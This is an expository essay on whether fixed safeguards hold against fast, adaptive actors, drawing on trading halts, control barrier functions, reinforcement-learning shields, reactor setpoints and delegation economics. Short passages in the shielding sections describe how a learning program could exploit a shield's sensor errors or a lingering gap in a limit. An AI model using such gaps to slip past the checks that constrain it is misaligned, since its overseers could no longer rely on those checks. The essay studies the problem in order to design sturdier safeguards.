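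### Do trading halts move stress elsewhere?

A trading halt can shift selling to other assets even if nobody is trying to evade the halt. An owner of the halted share who fears a further fall may sell a similar share instead, and a dealer who has lost money on the halted share may have to sell other holdings. But a halt may also protect other shares, because traders and programs stop reacting to the halted share's wild prices.

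*The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England working paper, tested which effect was stronger on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011. For most shares, a 10% move from the last auction price halted trading for about five minutes. The study compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its threshold but did not reach it in the next 15 minutes. It matched each halt with the five near-halts closest in date and time of day, then compared how the other shares traded over 15 minutes.

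The other shares were less volatile after halts than after near-halts, and the gap between their best buying and selling prices was slightly narrower. Brugler and colleagues put the fall in volatility at about half a standard deviation, which seems too large because they measured the fall in logarithms but divided it by the standard deviation of the original figures. With the standard deviation of the logarithms, which the paper also gives, the effect is about a seventh of a standard deviation, or a fall of roughly 7% in volatility. The result was only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Volatility was also about 3% lower before the halts than before the near-halts, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

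The study is still decent evidence that halts in single shares did not spread stress in London that summer. Its near-halts exclude cases where the price then reached the threshold, so they probably came from slightly calmer moments. This would tend to understate any calming effect of the halts.

US evidence suggests the opposite. In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu (2016) studied the single-stock circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash and found that trading volume and volatility rose in other shares during halts. They attributed this to speculative strategies such as pairs trading, in which a trader buys one share and sells a similar one short. If trading in one share is halted, the trader can adjust the position only by trading the other. But their sample had only 54 halts, and the US rule required a 10% price move within five minutes. Whatever caused such an extreme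 move might have disturbed related shares even without a halt.

There is less evidence on other venues. Brugler and colleagues did not test whether trading in the halted share moved elsewhere. According to their summary of the FCA's *Catching a falling knife*, which examined London halts in 2014 and 2015, trading conditions worsened on all UK venues just before and during a halt. Anyone who wanted to keep trading would therefore have faced worse conditions on other venues too. Conditions began to worsen before the halt, which suggests that the halt was not the only cause.

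Spillovers are probably worse when the whole market is under stress, and the London sample included no day as severe as 24 August 2015. Some market commentators thought overnight halts in US share-index futures made the next morning's turmoil worse, because traders use futures prices to judge where shares should open. A halt removes that information just when many other prices depend on it. Extending the halt to every venue would stop traders moving their orders elsewhere, but they would still lack the futures price.

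## When does a fixed limit hold whatever the actor does?

A dog on a two-metre chain can't bite a postman who stands three metres from the post, whatever it learns. Nobody has to predict what the dog will do, because the chain removes every action that would end in a bite. The leaky limits in the last section each left another way to do the same harm. A static safeguard that leaves no other way can hold against an actor of any intelligence, and control engineers have worked out when this happens.

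### Forward invariance and barrier functions

Engineers describe the safe states with a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car driving towards a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall. The safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth *h*, the set is invariant exactly when *h* is not falling at any point on the edge.

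A rule that applied only at the edge would let the car reach the wall at full speed and then demand an instant stop. The control barrier condition applies everywhere in the safe set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The distance to the edge may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as the edge gets closer.

If α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, with distance in metres and time in seconds, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 0.5*h*, because the distance shrinks at the car's speed *v*. The car may travel at 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from the wall, 5 when it is 10 metres away, and 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. A car that always goes as fast as the rule permits halves its distance every 1.4 seconds and never reaches the wall. A speed limiter can enforce the rule by allowing every requested speed that satisfies the condition and replacing any other with the nearest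 speed that does. Ames and colleagues recommend this approach because it changes the driver's choices as little as possible.

The proof assumes nothing about the driver, who may be a person, a fixed program or a program that has learned from a million attempts. Learning changes only which of the permitted speeds the driver asks for, and all of them are safe. The rule need not be stricter than safety requires. Ames and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded safe set, a condition of this form holds there for some choice of α.

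The rule *v* ≤ 0.5*h* works only if the car can change speed instantly, as the proof assumes. At 60 metres, the rule permits 30 metres per second, but a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from that speed. Defining *h* as the distance left over after an emergency stop fixes this. The highest safe speed at 60 metres is then about 24 metres per second.

That number depends on the brakes. Suppose rain halves their force and nobody changes the rule. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, is just safe under the rule, but it would still hit the wall at 14 metres per second under full braking.

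Small errors matter less, because the condition also applies slightly outside the safe set, where *h* is negative. There the condition forces *h* to rise, which brings the system back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. If our first car always rolled half a metre per second faster than its limiter calculated, it could end up one metre past the edge. Engineers who know this can set the edge one metre in front of the real wall.

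### Shields for programs that learn

A program trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. It will try harmful actions unless something stops it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a "shield" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks each chosen action and replaces the unsafe ones.

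To build a shield, engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. A computer then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. It finds every state from which the system can stay safe forever, even against the worst of those moves, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of these states.

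One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the program from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Both limits leave a litre to spare, and between these limits the program is free to learn how to save energy.

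In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, but with one it never crashed. The shielded programs did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four test domains, and often learned faster. These were small simulated worlds whose rules the researchers knew, so the results show that shields work when the model of the world is right, but not how often engineers would get the model right elsewhere.

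The shield has to stay on after training. If it silently replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the program gets the reward, training doesn't discourage the program from choosing the unsafe action. Even penalizing those choices doesn't guarantee that the program will stop making them.

The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. When the computer solves the game, it counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the system, so the proof doesn't cover that behaviour. For example, if a broken pipe let in 5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank within the three seconds.

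Opponents that learn are easier to handle, as long as the model includes every move they can make. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which a program must avoid being caught by an opponent. The researchers computed the shield once, before training, and assumed that the opponent would always make its most dangerous move, so an opponent that learned to play better would gain no advantage against the shield.

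### Limits on risk

Absolute safety is often impossible. If every route across an icy field carries some chance of a fall, a shield that allows no avoidable risk may block most of a robot's useful actions. Engineers may prefer to cap the probability of disaster, but a cap is much harder to enforce.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a cap on the probability of disaster and leave every safe program alone. They used an example similar to this one. Suppose the cap is 50%, and a fair coin sends a robot into room A or room B. Each room offers a safe action and one that is certain to cause a disaster. A program that takes the dangerous action in only one room has a 50% chance of disaster, which is within the cap. A program that takes it in both rooms is certain to cause a disaster. When the robot is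 about to take the dangerous action in one room, the shield has no information about what the program would have done in the other. To enforce the cap, the shield has to block the dangerous action in at least one room, and it then interferes with a program that takes the action only in that room and was within the cap.

Many practical shields block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. This does not guarantee that the risk stays under the cap, because Heck and colleagues show that a program can take several actions that each pass the test but together exceed the cap. Limits on single orders can fail in the same way if there is no limit on the total. Heck and colleagues also built shields that do guarantee the cap and become less restrictive as they process more records of past behaviour, but these shields may need very many records.

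*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution, a shield that gives the program a risk budget to divide among the possible outcomes before the actual outcome is known. In the coin example, the program could assign 100% to room A and nothing to room B, or the reverse, since both average 50%. The shield then enforces the budget for whichever room the robot enters. Any program that respects the cap can still run, provided it declares its allocation in advance.

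The same paper also covers probabilities that aren't known exactly. If a robot slips three times in 100 trials, the best estimate is 3%, but the true rate could easily be 5%, and a shield built on 3% would then permit too much risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a range that contains the true rate with a chosen level of confidence, and build the shield for the worst rate in that range. More data narrows the range and makes the shield less strict. In their experiments, these shields stayed within the cap, while shields built on single estimates could exceed it.

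Other recent methods have weaker guarantees because they learn part of the safeguard. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a trained component estimates risk, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports fewer violations than rival methods when the physics of a simulation changes, but does not eliminate them. A shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started without a correct model and learned one as it ran. In most environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield given the true model from the start.

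Sensor errors pose a subtler problem. A shield that relies on a camera depends on an estimate of how often the camera is wrong, which engineers make from past data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that conditions in use never exactly match those data, partly because the controller's own choices change what the sensors encounter. Learning could therefore matter after all. If a program earns more reward in places where the camera gives the shield wrong readings, training may lead it there, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

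### How much room a delay needs

Even a limit with the right model can act too late. Suppose a faulty program's unwanted position keeps growing at a rate proportional to its size, so that after *t* seconds it has multiplied by e^(λ*t*). The firm wants to keep it below a maximum *X*, and its safeguard takes τ seconds to measure the position, decide and block further orders. If the safeguard starts to act when the position reaches a threshold θ, the position will have grown to θe^(λτ) by the time the block takes effect. To keep this below *X*, the firm needs

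θ ≤ *X*e^(−λτ).

In terms of the doubling time *D* = (ln 2)/λ, the condition is θ ≤ *X* · 2^(−τ/*D*). Only the ratio of the delay to the doubling time matters. If the actor becomes ten times faster, the delay must be ten times shorter to keep the same threshold.

The table assumes a maximum of 10% of the firm's capital and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The last column shows how large the position would get if the firm had set its threshold for the slowest program and never changed it.

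| Doubling time | Highest safe threshold | Position reached with a 9.3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.3% | 10% |
| 0.1 seconds | 5% | 19% |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.01% | More than 9,000% |

A program can defeat an unchanged limit just by running faster, even if it learns nothing about the limit. A firm that buys faster hardware weakens its own safeguard in the same way.

If normal business already moves the position by 1% of capital, a threshold below 1% would constantly interrupt trading, so the firm can't usefully lower the threshold past that point. With the same maximum and delay, no workable threshold exists once the doubling time falls below about 0.03 seconds. The firm would then have to shorten the delay or slow the program down, for instance by capping how many orders it can send per second.

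With a cap of that kind, growth at a constant rate *r* requires only θ ≤ *X* − *r*τ. Knight Capital's router accumulated unwanted positions at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. A block that took 0.1 seconds would have let through about $250,000 more in positions, a tiny amount compared with the firm's loss.

### Does a limit have to be as complex as the actor?

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), formulated the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states or actions available. People often summarise the law as requiring a regulator to have at least as much variety as whatever it regulates. By that summary, a simple limit that can only permit or refuse seems unable to control a learner with millions of strategies.

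Ashby's result assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 responses. At least 4 disturbances must then get the same response, so they lead to 4 different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To produce a single outcome every time, the regulator would need 12 responses.

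Safety rarely requires a single outcome. If 4 outcomes are acceptable, the regulator may need only 3 responses. A constraint also reduces the actor's variety by making many different actions lead to the same result, so the regulator doesn't need a separate response to each one. For example, when an exchange refuses all orders above a certain size, a thousand different oversized orders all end with no trade.

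A shield may need little variety. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a neural network steered a car using the car's position and heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall, and this was enough to prevent every crash.

Simple limits can hold whatever the actor does, but they also block useful actions. A limit that can't distinguish a harmful action from a useful one has to permit both or refuse both. A crude limit can still be safe if people will accept many unnecessary refusals, and it needs a wider range of responses only to allow more useful activity. Designers also have to consider the range of routes to harm, because an actor with twelve routes needs only one that the limit doesn't cover, and learning is a good way to find it.

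### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors have the most thoroughly worked-out safeguards of this kind. Instruments measure quantities such as power, temperature and pressure, and the protection system shuts the reactor down if any of these quantities passes its set point. In many designs, it drops in rods that absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

US regulations require set points at which automatic action corrects a problem before a nuclear plant exceeds a safety limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how to leave enough margin. If the safety calculations assume that a shutdown begins by the time power reaches 118% of normal, and the instruments could read up to 6 percentage points too low, the set point can be no higher than 112%. The industry standard that the NRC endorses requires an estimate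 of random error that covers 95% of cases, with 95% confidence.

Instruments also drift. In the guidance's example, a sensor may drift by 0.25% in six months but is calibrated every two years. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives 1%, while treating the drifts as independent random errors gives 0.5%. Regulators and industry have debated which method to use. The NRC reports that set points with too little allowance for drift have caused operating problems and may have let some plants run outside their permitted conditions.

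Designers also account for the protection system's own delay. The NRC's review of the AP1000, a US reactor design, lists the delays before shutdown among the assumptions behind the accident calculations. If the control rods withdraw by mistake, power rises quickly, but the hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. According to an AP1000 design document on the NRC's website, this effect limits the power until the automatic shutdown takes over. In terms of the delay formula, growth slows by itself while the safeguard is still responding.

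The calculations are deliberately pessimistic. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), analysts should assume that the shutdown signal comes at the worst end of its possible range, that ordinary control systems do not help, and that one further component fails, typically the one whose failure does the most harm. The safety systems must cope alone at first, and analysts may count on the operators only after a minimum wait. The guidance gives the example of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

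People can't be the safeguard against anything that grows quickly if there is a 30-minute wait before they act. A fault that doubled every ten minutes would grow eightfold in that time, so an alarm would have to sound at an eighth of the dangerous level.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies a similar rule. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) gives operators the full 30 minutes, counted from the signal that the plant needs protection, to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan. If they then need ten minutes to reach a valve and five to close it, the plant has to stay safe without them for 45 minutes. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure did not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It rests on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation.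 Knight's technicians fit that premise well, since they spread the fault to seven working servers while trying to fix it.

Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly. ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping a crane when an alarm sounds. The rule covers only faults that the plant's designers planned for, and severe accidents beyond those get a separate analysis. In 2026 ONR opened a consultation on a new edition of the principles behind the rule, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

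Reactors are good evidence that fixed limits can handle processes much faster than people can react. But they provide no evidence about whether such limits hold against a system that adapts, because neutrons don't change their behaviour when engineers move a set point.

### Five conditions, and what markets lack

The guarantee rests on five conditions. Reactor designers work hard to meet all of them, while limits on share prices meet few:

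| Condition | Reactor protection | Limits on share prices |
|---|---|---|
| The limit measures the harm | Close stand-ins, such as fuel temperature, with a margin | No, since a large fall in price may be justified |
| It covers every route to the harm | Designers analyse each type of fault they can identify | Only in part, because traders can use related products |
| It acts fast enough | Yes, for the faults in the analysis | Yes for refusing orders, less reliably for halts |
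| There is a safe state to fall back on | Shutdown, provided that cooling continues | No, because a halt traps people in their positions |
| The model is valid | Engineers test it against experiments and plant data | No, because traders respond to the limit itself |

The need for a safe state is easy to overlook. For a shield, this means that at least one safe action must always remain. Stopping is safe for a car on an empty test track but not in the fast lane of a motorway. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its safety systems must keep cooling it. When trading stops, companies' fortunes keep changing and debts still fall due, but investors can no longer adjust.

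The most serious weakness of fixed limits in markets is probably the model of how traders behave. Engineers can use old measurements to choose a new set point because the physics of the fuel stays the same. Old prices are a poorer guide to a new market threshold because the threshold itself changes how traders behave, which is known as the magnet effect. A worst-case model would avoid this problem, but in the worst case traders might all sell at once or all refuse to buy, and no rule about permitted trades can make anyone buy.

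Markets come closest to meeting the condition on speed. An exchange can check an order against a price band before executing it, which leaves no delay in which harm can grow. A halt can start only after a measurement, which may be out of date, as it was on 24 August 2015.

Market limits can still give firm guarantees about narrower things. A price band that covers every trading venue prevents a share from trading at one cent when the band's lower edge is $95, but it can't ensure that $95 is a fair price. A broker can guarantee more about its own orders. If all of a program's orders have to pass through a cumulative limit of $50 million a day, the limit holds whatever the program has learned. Enforcing the limit requires only correct addition, not a model of other traders, and refusing a new order is usually safe. But $50 million of orders may still move the price of a small company's shares,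 and the limit doesn't measure that effect.

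## Must a slow rule-maker lose to a fast learner?

Few real limits close off every way of doing harm. An actor that learns within hours will probably find any remaining way long before people who revise the rule once a year do. But game theory gives a reason to doubt that the rule-maker must lose. Everyone else has to adapt to a fixed rule, and a rule-maker who can predict how they will adapt can allow for that in advance.

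### Setting a threshold for people who will game it

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to rules that accept some people and reject others. In its example, a school learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well and uses this for admissions, and parents who hear about it fill an attic with unread books. In the model, a rule-maker who knows how much money or effort such changes take publishes a rule, and then everyone makes whatever change leaves them best off.

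Suppose the rule is a single threshold, acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and each unit of movement subtracts *c* from that benefit. A person below the threshold gains by moving up to it exactly when the distance is less than 1/*c*. A rule-maker who wants to accept people whose true value is above *T* should therefore set the threshold at *T* + 1/*c*.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with credit scores above 600. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their scores by one point for every $10 they spend on tricks, such as opening credit cards they don't need. They will spend up to $500, which buys 50 points. If the bank sets its threshold at 600, it lends to people with true scores above 550. If it sets the threshold at 650, it lends to exactly the people it wanted. How quickly applicants learn doesn't matter, because the bank chose 650 on the assumption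 that they would find their best reply.

The drawback is that some good applicants also have to inflate their scores. Somebody with a true score of 610, for example, must spend $400 on useless credit cards to get a loan that the bank wants to make.

Working out the best rule can also be hard. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases like this one, where the cost depends only on separate scores for where people start and where they end up. For more general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do this in every case unless P = NP. But a rule-maker may not need the perfect rule. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' approach beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were far from the true ones.

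A rule-maker can also keep its rule secret, as some European exchanges do with their price limits. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a secretive rule-maker doesn't know what people think the rule is, so it can't be sure how they will respond. Secrecy therefore removes some of the foresight that makes leading worthwhile.

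### The slower side leads

The bank leads because its threshold stays the same while applicants adjust. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If one side updates much less often than the other, repeated play settles at the outcome in which the slower side leads, whether that is the rule-maker or the actors.

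Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets through it. If the filter instead retrains every two hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, it has adjusted to the new emails long before they count the week's clicks. Spammers then do best by writing emails that will lead the filter to retrain in a way that suits them, so the filter's owner has become the follower by being faster.

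According to Zrnic and colleagues, other researchers observed ride-hailing drivers exploiting how quickly a platform's pricing algorithm reacted. The drivers logged off together so that the platform would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. They would have had no reason to do this if the platform had revised its fares only once a month.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading and is sometimes better. A goalkeeper, for example, would rather see the kick before diving. Commitment helps a rule-maker only when the two sides have some interests in common, as a bank and a creditworthy applicant do.

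Even then, both sides may do better if the actors lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this with a simple model. A bank predicts how well a loan will go by multiplying a measurement of each applicant by a weight. The measurement has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correct weight is 1 if nobody cheats. Applicants can cheat by adding up to 2 to their measurements.

If the bank leads, it expects everyone to add the full 2. Inflation makes the measurement less informative, and the best weight when everyone adds *m* is 1/(1 + *m*²), so the bank chooses 0.2. Each applicant's prediction rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the applicants lead, they know that the bank will give the measurement less weight if they add more. Their gain is *m*/(1 + *m*²), which is largest at *m* = 1, so they add only 1 and gain 0.5. The bank also does better, because its avoidable loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

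This example depends on the odd restriction that the bank's formula has no constant term, so the bank can't subtract what everybody has added. If it could, it would have no avoidable loss, whichever side led. A second model, in which only the bad risks inflate their measurements, is more convincing. There too, neither side ever does worse when the applicants lead, and in simulations both did strictly better with the applicants leading when good risks were scarcer and applicants could inflate their measurements more.

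The result about speed rests on several assumptions:

- One side updates far more often than the other.
- The actors are "no-regret" learners, so over many rounds their average result becomes as good as that of the best single choice in hindsight.
- Each side always has exactly one best reply.
- When the rule-maker leads, its loss, after allowing for the actors' replies, is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that small improvements lead to the best rule.
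- The actors update at a fixed pace, which the rule-maker knows.

Zrnic and colleagues point out that actors who could choose their own pace might compete with the rule-maker to be slower. If both sides wanted to lead, each might wait for the other forever.

The rule-maker in this model also learns by trial and error. It tries slightly different rules, waits for the actors to respond, and moves towards whatever worked better. The guaranteed limit on its average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of revisions, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many revisions. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds. The US overnight price bands took ten weeks to win approval, and at that pace 50,000 revisions would take about 9,600 years. Being slow makes the rule-maker the leader, but it also allows very few attempts, so the rule-maker has to work out most of the actors' response beforehand.

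### A cap on somebody who knows more

Actors are often better informed than the rule-maker, as well as faster. A trader may know how much risk is worth taking today, while the risk manager knows only what is reasonable in general. Economists study this as a delegation problem, in which a principal (the manager) can't pay or fine an agent (the trader) for particular choices and can only decide which choices to allow. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977, and Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit him with proving that a simple cap is the best control in what became the standard case.

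Suppose the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean using a trading desk's whole risk budget. The trader knows θ but always wants θ + 0.1, perhaps because gains raise the trader's bonus more than losses reduce it. The manager doesn't know θ, and loses the square of the difference between θ and the trader's action.

With no limit, the trader always overshoots by 0.1 and the manager loses 0.1² = 0.0100. With a cap, the trader overshoots as before until θ + 0.1 reaches the cap, and chooses the cap for every higher θ. The best cap equals the average right action in the cases where it binds. If it binds whenever θ is above some value *k*, then

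*k* + 0.1 = (*k* + 1)/2,

which gives *k* = 0.8 and a cap of 0.9. Four times in five, the loss is still 0.0100. In the other fifth of cases the trader chooses exactly 0.9 while θ lies between 0.8 and 1, and the average loss is about 0.0033. The expected loss overall is about 0.0087.

| Cap | Share of decisions exactly at the cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.0093 |
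| 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.0153 |

The best cap removes only 13% of the loss, because the trader still takes too much on most days. A cap removes a larger share of the loss when the trader is more biased. If the trader wanted 0.3 too much, the best cap would be 0.7. It would bind 60% of the time and cut the expected loss by 40%.

The manager would not do better by also banning some actions in the middle, say everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A trader who wanted 0.45 would choose 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 would choose 0.6. These changes cancel out on average, so the trader's choices would be just as biased as before but less precise. No other set of permitted actions beats the cap in this case, even though the trader has perfect information and the manager never learns anything.

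The best cap therefore has a fifth of all decisions exactly at the limit. Such bunching is a general feature of these problems. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study people who want to stop themselves from overspending later, and find that the best rule always gives everyone above some level of need the same choice. If the people with the greatest need could choose for themselves, they would spend more than the rule-maker would want for anyone, so letting their choices differ brings no benefit. Clustering at a limit is therefore not in itself evidence that the limit has failed.

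Displacement can produce the same pattern. Suppose the trader has a second account that the cap doesn't cover and puts the excess there whenever θ is above 0.8. The expected loss returns to 0.0100, but the first account looks the same as before, with a fifth of its positions at 0.9.

### When a simple cap is the right rule

Later work has asked how far the result extends beyond the standard case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions under which the principal should allow a single unbroken range of actions, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In Ball and Gao's version, with a constant bias, a single range is optimal as long as high values of θ don't become rare too quickly. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, extended the theory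 to trade agreements between governments that know more about their own economies than their partners do. In *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers* (2021), they found conditions under which a price cap is the best way to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator can't see.

Other cases call for a different shape of rule. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) considers a case where only a few actions are ever right. If the right action in our example were always 0, 0.5 or 1, the manager could allow only those three. A trader who wanted 0.6 when 0.5 was right would then choose 0.5, and the loss would fall to zero. Ball and Gao study an agent who must make an effort to learn θ. The manager may then do better to ban the actions around the one an ignorant trader would choose, so that the trader loses more by staying ignorant.

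A rule-maker can also make an action burdensome without banning it. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that a rule-maker can benefit from requiring paperwork that has no other use from an agent who wants to take certain actions. The EU rule that a trading firm can release a blocked order only after its risk department has checked it probably has some of this effect, in addition to catching mistakes.

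### What commitment is worth

The manager in the cap example does better by promising not to use what the trader's choices reveal. When the trader picks 0.5, the manager can work out that the right action is 0.4 and could cut the position to that. But a trader who expected this would ask for more to begin with. If the manager acted on every request in this way, the two would be playing a game of "cheap talk", which the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. The trader could then credibly tell the manager only whether θ was above or below 0.3, and the manager would respond with 0.65 or 0.15 respectively. The expected loss would be about 0.031, three and a half times the loss under the fixed cap.

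In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the general case for commitment in economic policy. They showed that the argument for discretion overlooked how people behave when they expect the government to use its discretion. According to Fischer's 1988 review of the debate, discretion had until then seemed at least as good as any rule, since a government with discretion could always choose to do what the rule required.

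Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 by building there, but each could expect $50,000 of flood damage unless the government builds a $4 million levee. Once the houses are up, the levee is worth building, because it prevents $5 million of damage. The families know this, so they build. The public then pays $4 million for benefits of $2 million, even though the government made the best decision available at every point. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, nobody would build there. Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. A government that always does what looks best at the moment ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment, because people expect the inflation.

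They concluded that rules should be simple enough that everyone would notice a departure from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that any change to tax, spending or monetary rules take effect only after two years. By that standard, the slow procedure for changing US price bands has some value, because no exchange can loosen a band in the middle of a crash to please its customers. The emergency exception is a weak point, though, because it would also cover a flood.

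Reputation, like delay, can make a promise credible. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), a principal deals with a long series of agents and has a reputation to protect. When the agents' bias is small, simple thresholds are the best arrangement for almost any pattern of right actions.

### What commitment costs

A rule that can't change also can't respond to things nobody foresaw. Amador, Werning and Angeletos analyse this trade-off for someone who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also genuinely need the money. For many patterns of need, the best rule forces the person to save a minimum amount and leaves everything else open. The rule should leave less freedom the stronger the temptation is relative to the variation in needs, and no choice at all if temptation is strong and needs vary little. If needs vary a lot, a strict rule does more harm than the temptation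 would.

Halac and Yared examine the same trade-off for governments that tend to overspend. A fiscal rule can't list the right policy for every possible shock. They focus on shocks that last for several periods, which are a particular problem for a static safeguard because a threshold that is wrong today will probably still be wrong tomorrow.

The cap example shows which changes do the most damage. The table compares the old cap of 0.9 with a cap that the manager resets after each change:

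| What changes | Loss with no cap | Loss with the old cap | Loss with the best new cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| The trader wants 0.3 too much | 0.0900 | 0.0633 | 0.0540 |
| The trader opens a second account | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0087, if it covers both accounts |
| The right action can be anything up to 2 | 0.0100 | 0.2260 | 0.0093 |

If the trader becomes greedier, the old cap still provides most of the benefit of a new one. If the trader opens a second account, the cap becomes useless but not harmful. The worst case comes from a change in conditions, not from gaming. When the right action is often well above 0.9, losses are more than 20 times as large with the old cap as with no cap. Firms are therefore right to loosen some limits in unusual markets, as Citigroup did in March 2020, but they should review those limits afterwards.

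### When the rule-maker can't predict the response

The case for slowness depends on the rule-maker being able to predict what actors will do. The bank set its threshold at 650 because it knew that a point cost $10. If a new service sells points for $5, applicants can afford 100 of them, and the bank lends to everyone with a true score above 550. If only half of the applicants know about the service, no single threshold separates good risks from bad ones. At 650, the bank accepts bad risks who use the service, and at 700 it rejects good risks who don't.

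Some kinds of ignorance are less damaging. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, considers a principal who doesn't know how biased each agent is. A single cap for all agents is still the best rule if large errors are sufficiently worse for the principal than small ones. But this principal still knows which actions are possible and can block any of them.

The first US export controls on AI chips show what happens when a leader misses an option. In the terms of Zrnic and colleagues, the government was the slower side and should have had the leader's advantage, but it hadn't allowed for a chip like Nvidia's A800. With a better forecast, it could have started with something like its 2023 rule, and Nvidia's speed would have mattered much less. New options are harder to plan for, because even a rule-maker who understands every existing product can't list the ones nobody has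 designed yet. An actor that searches quickly also finds new options sooner, so its speed matters again even if the rule-maker made no mistake at the start.

Slowness also gives no protection if actors can influence the next rule. A company that expects to persuade the government to loosen a threshold has less reason to adapt to it, however long the revision takes. Actors may change their behaviour now to affect the revision, as the drivers did when they logged off. Investors who see a rule dropped within days, as China's circuit breaker was, have good reason to doubt that the next one will last.

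## Can limits that adjust themselves do better?

When conditions change, an old threshold can do more harm than having none. People can review thresholds from time to time, but they may take years to replace one, while a formula can adjust it within seconds. Such a limit is still a static safeguard because the formula stays fixed, even though the threshold changes with the market. Exchanges and clearing houses use formulas to move reference prices and to scale limits with volatility. Some exchanges also hide or randomise their thresholds so that traders can't plan around them.

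### Bands that follow the price

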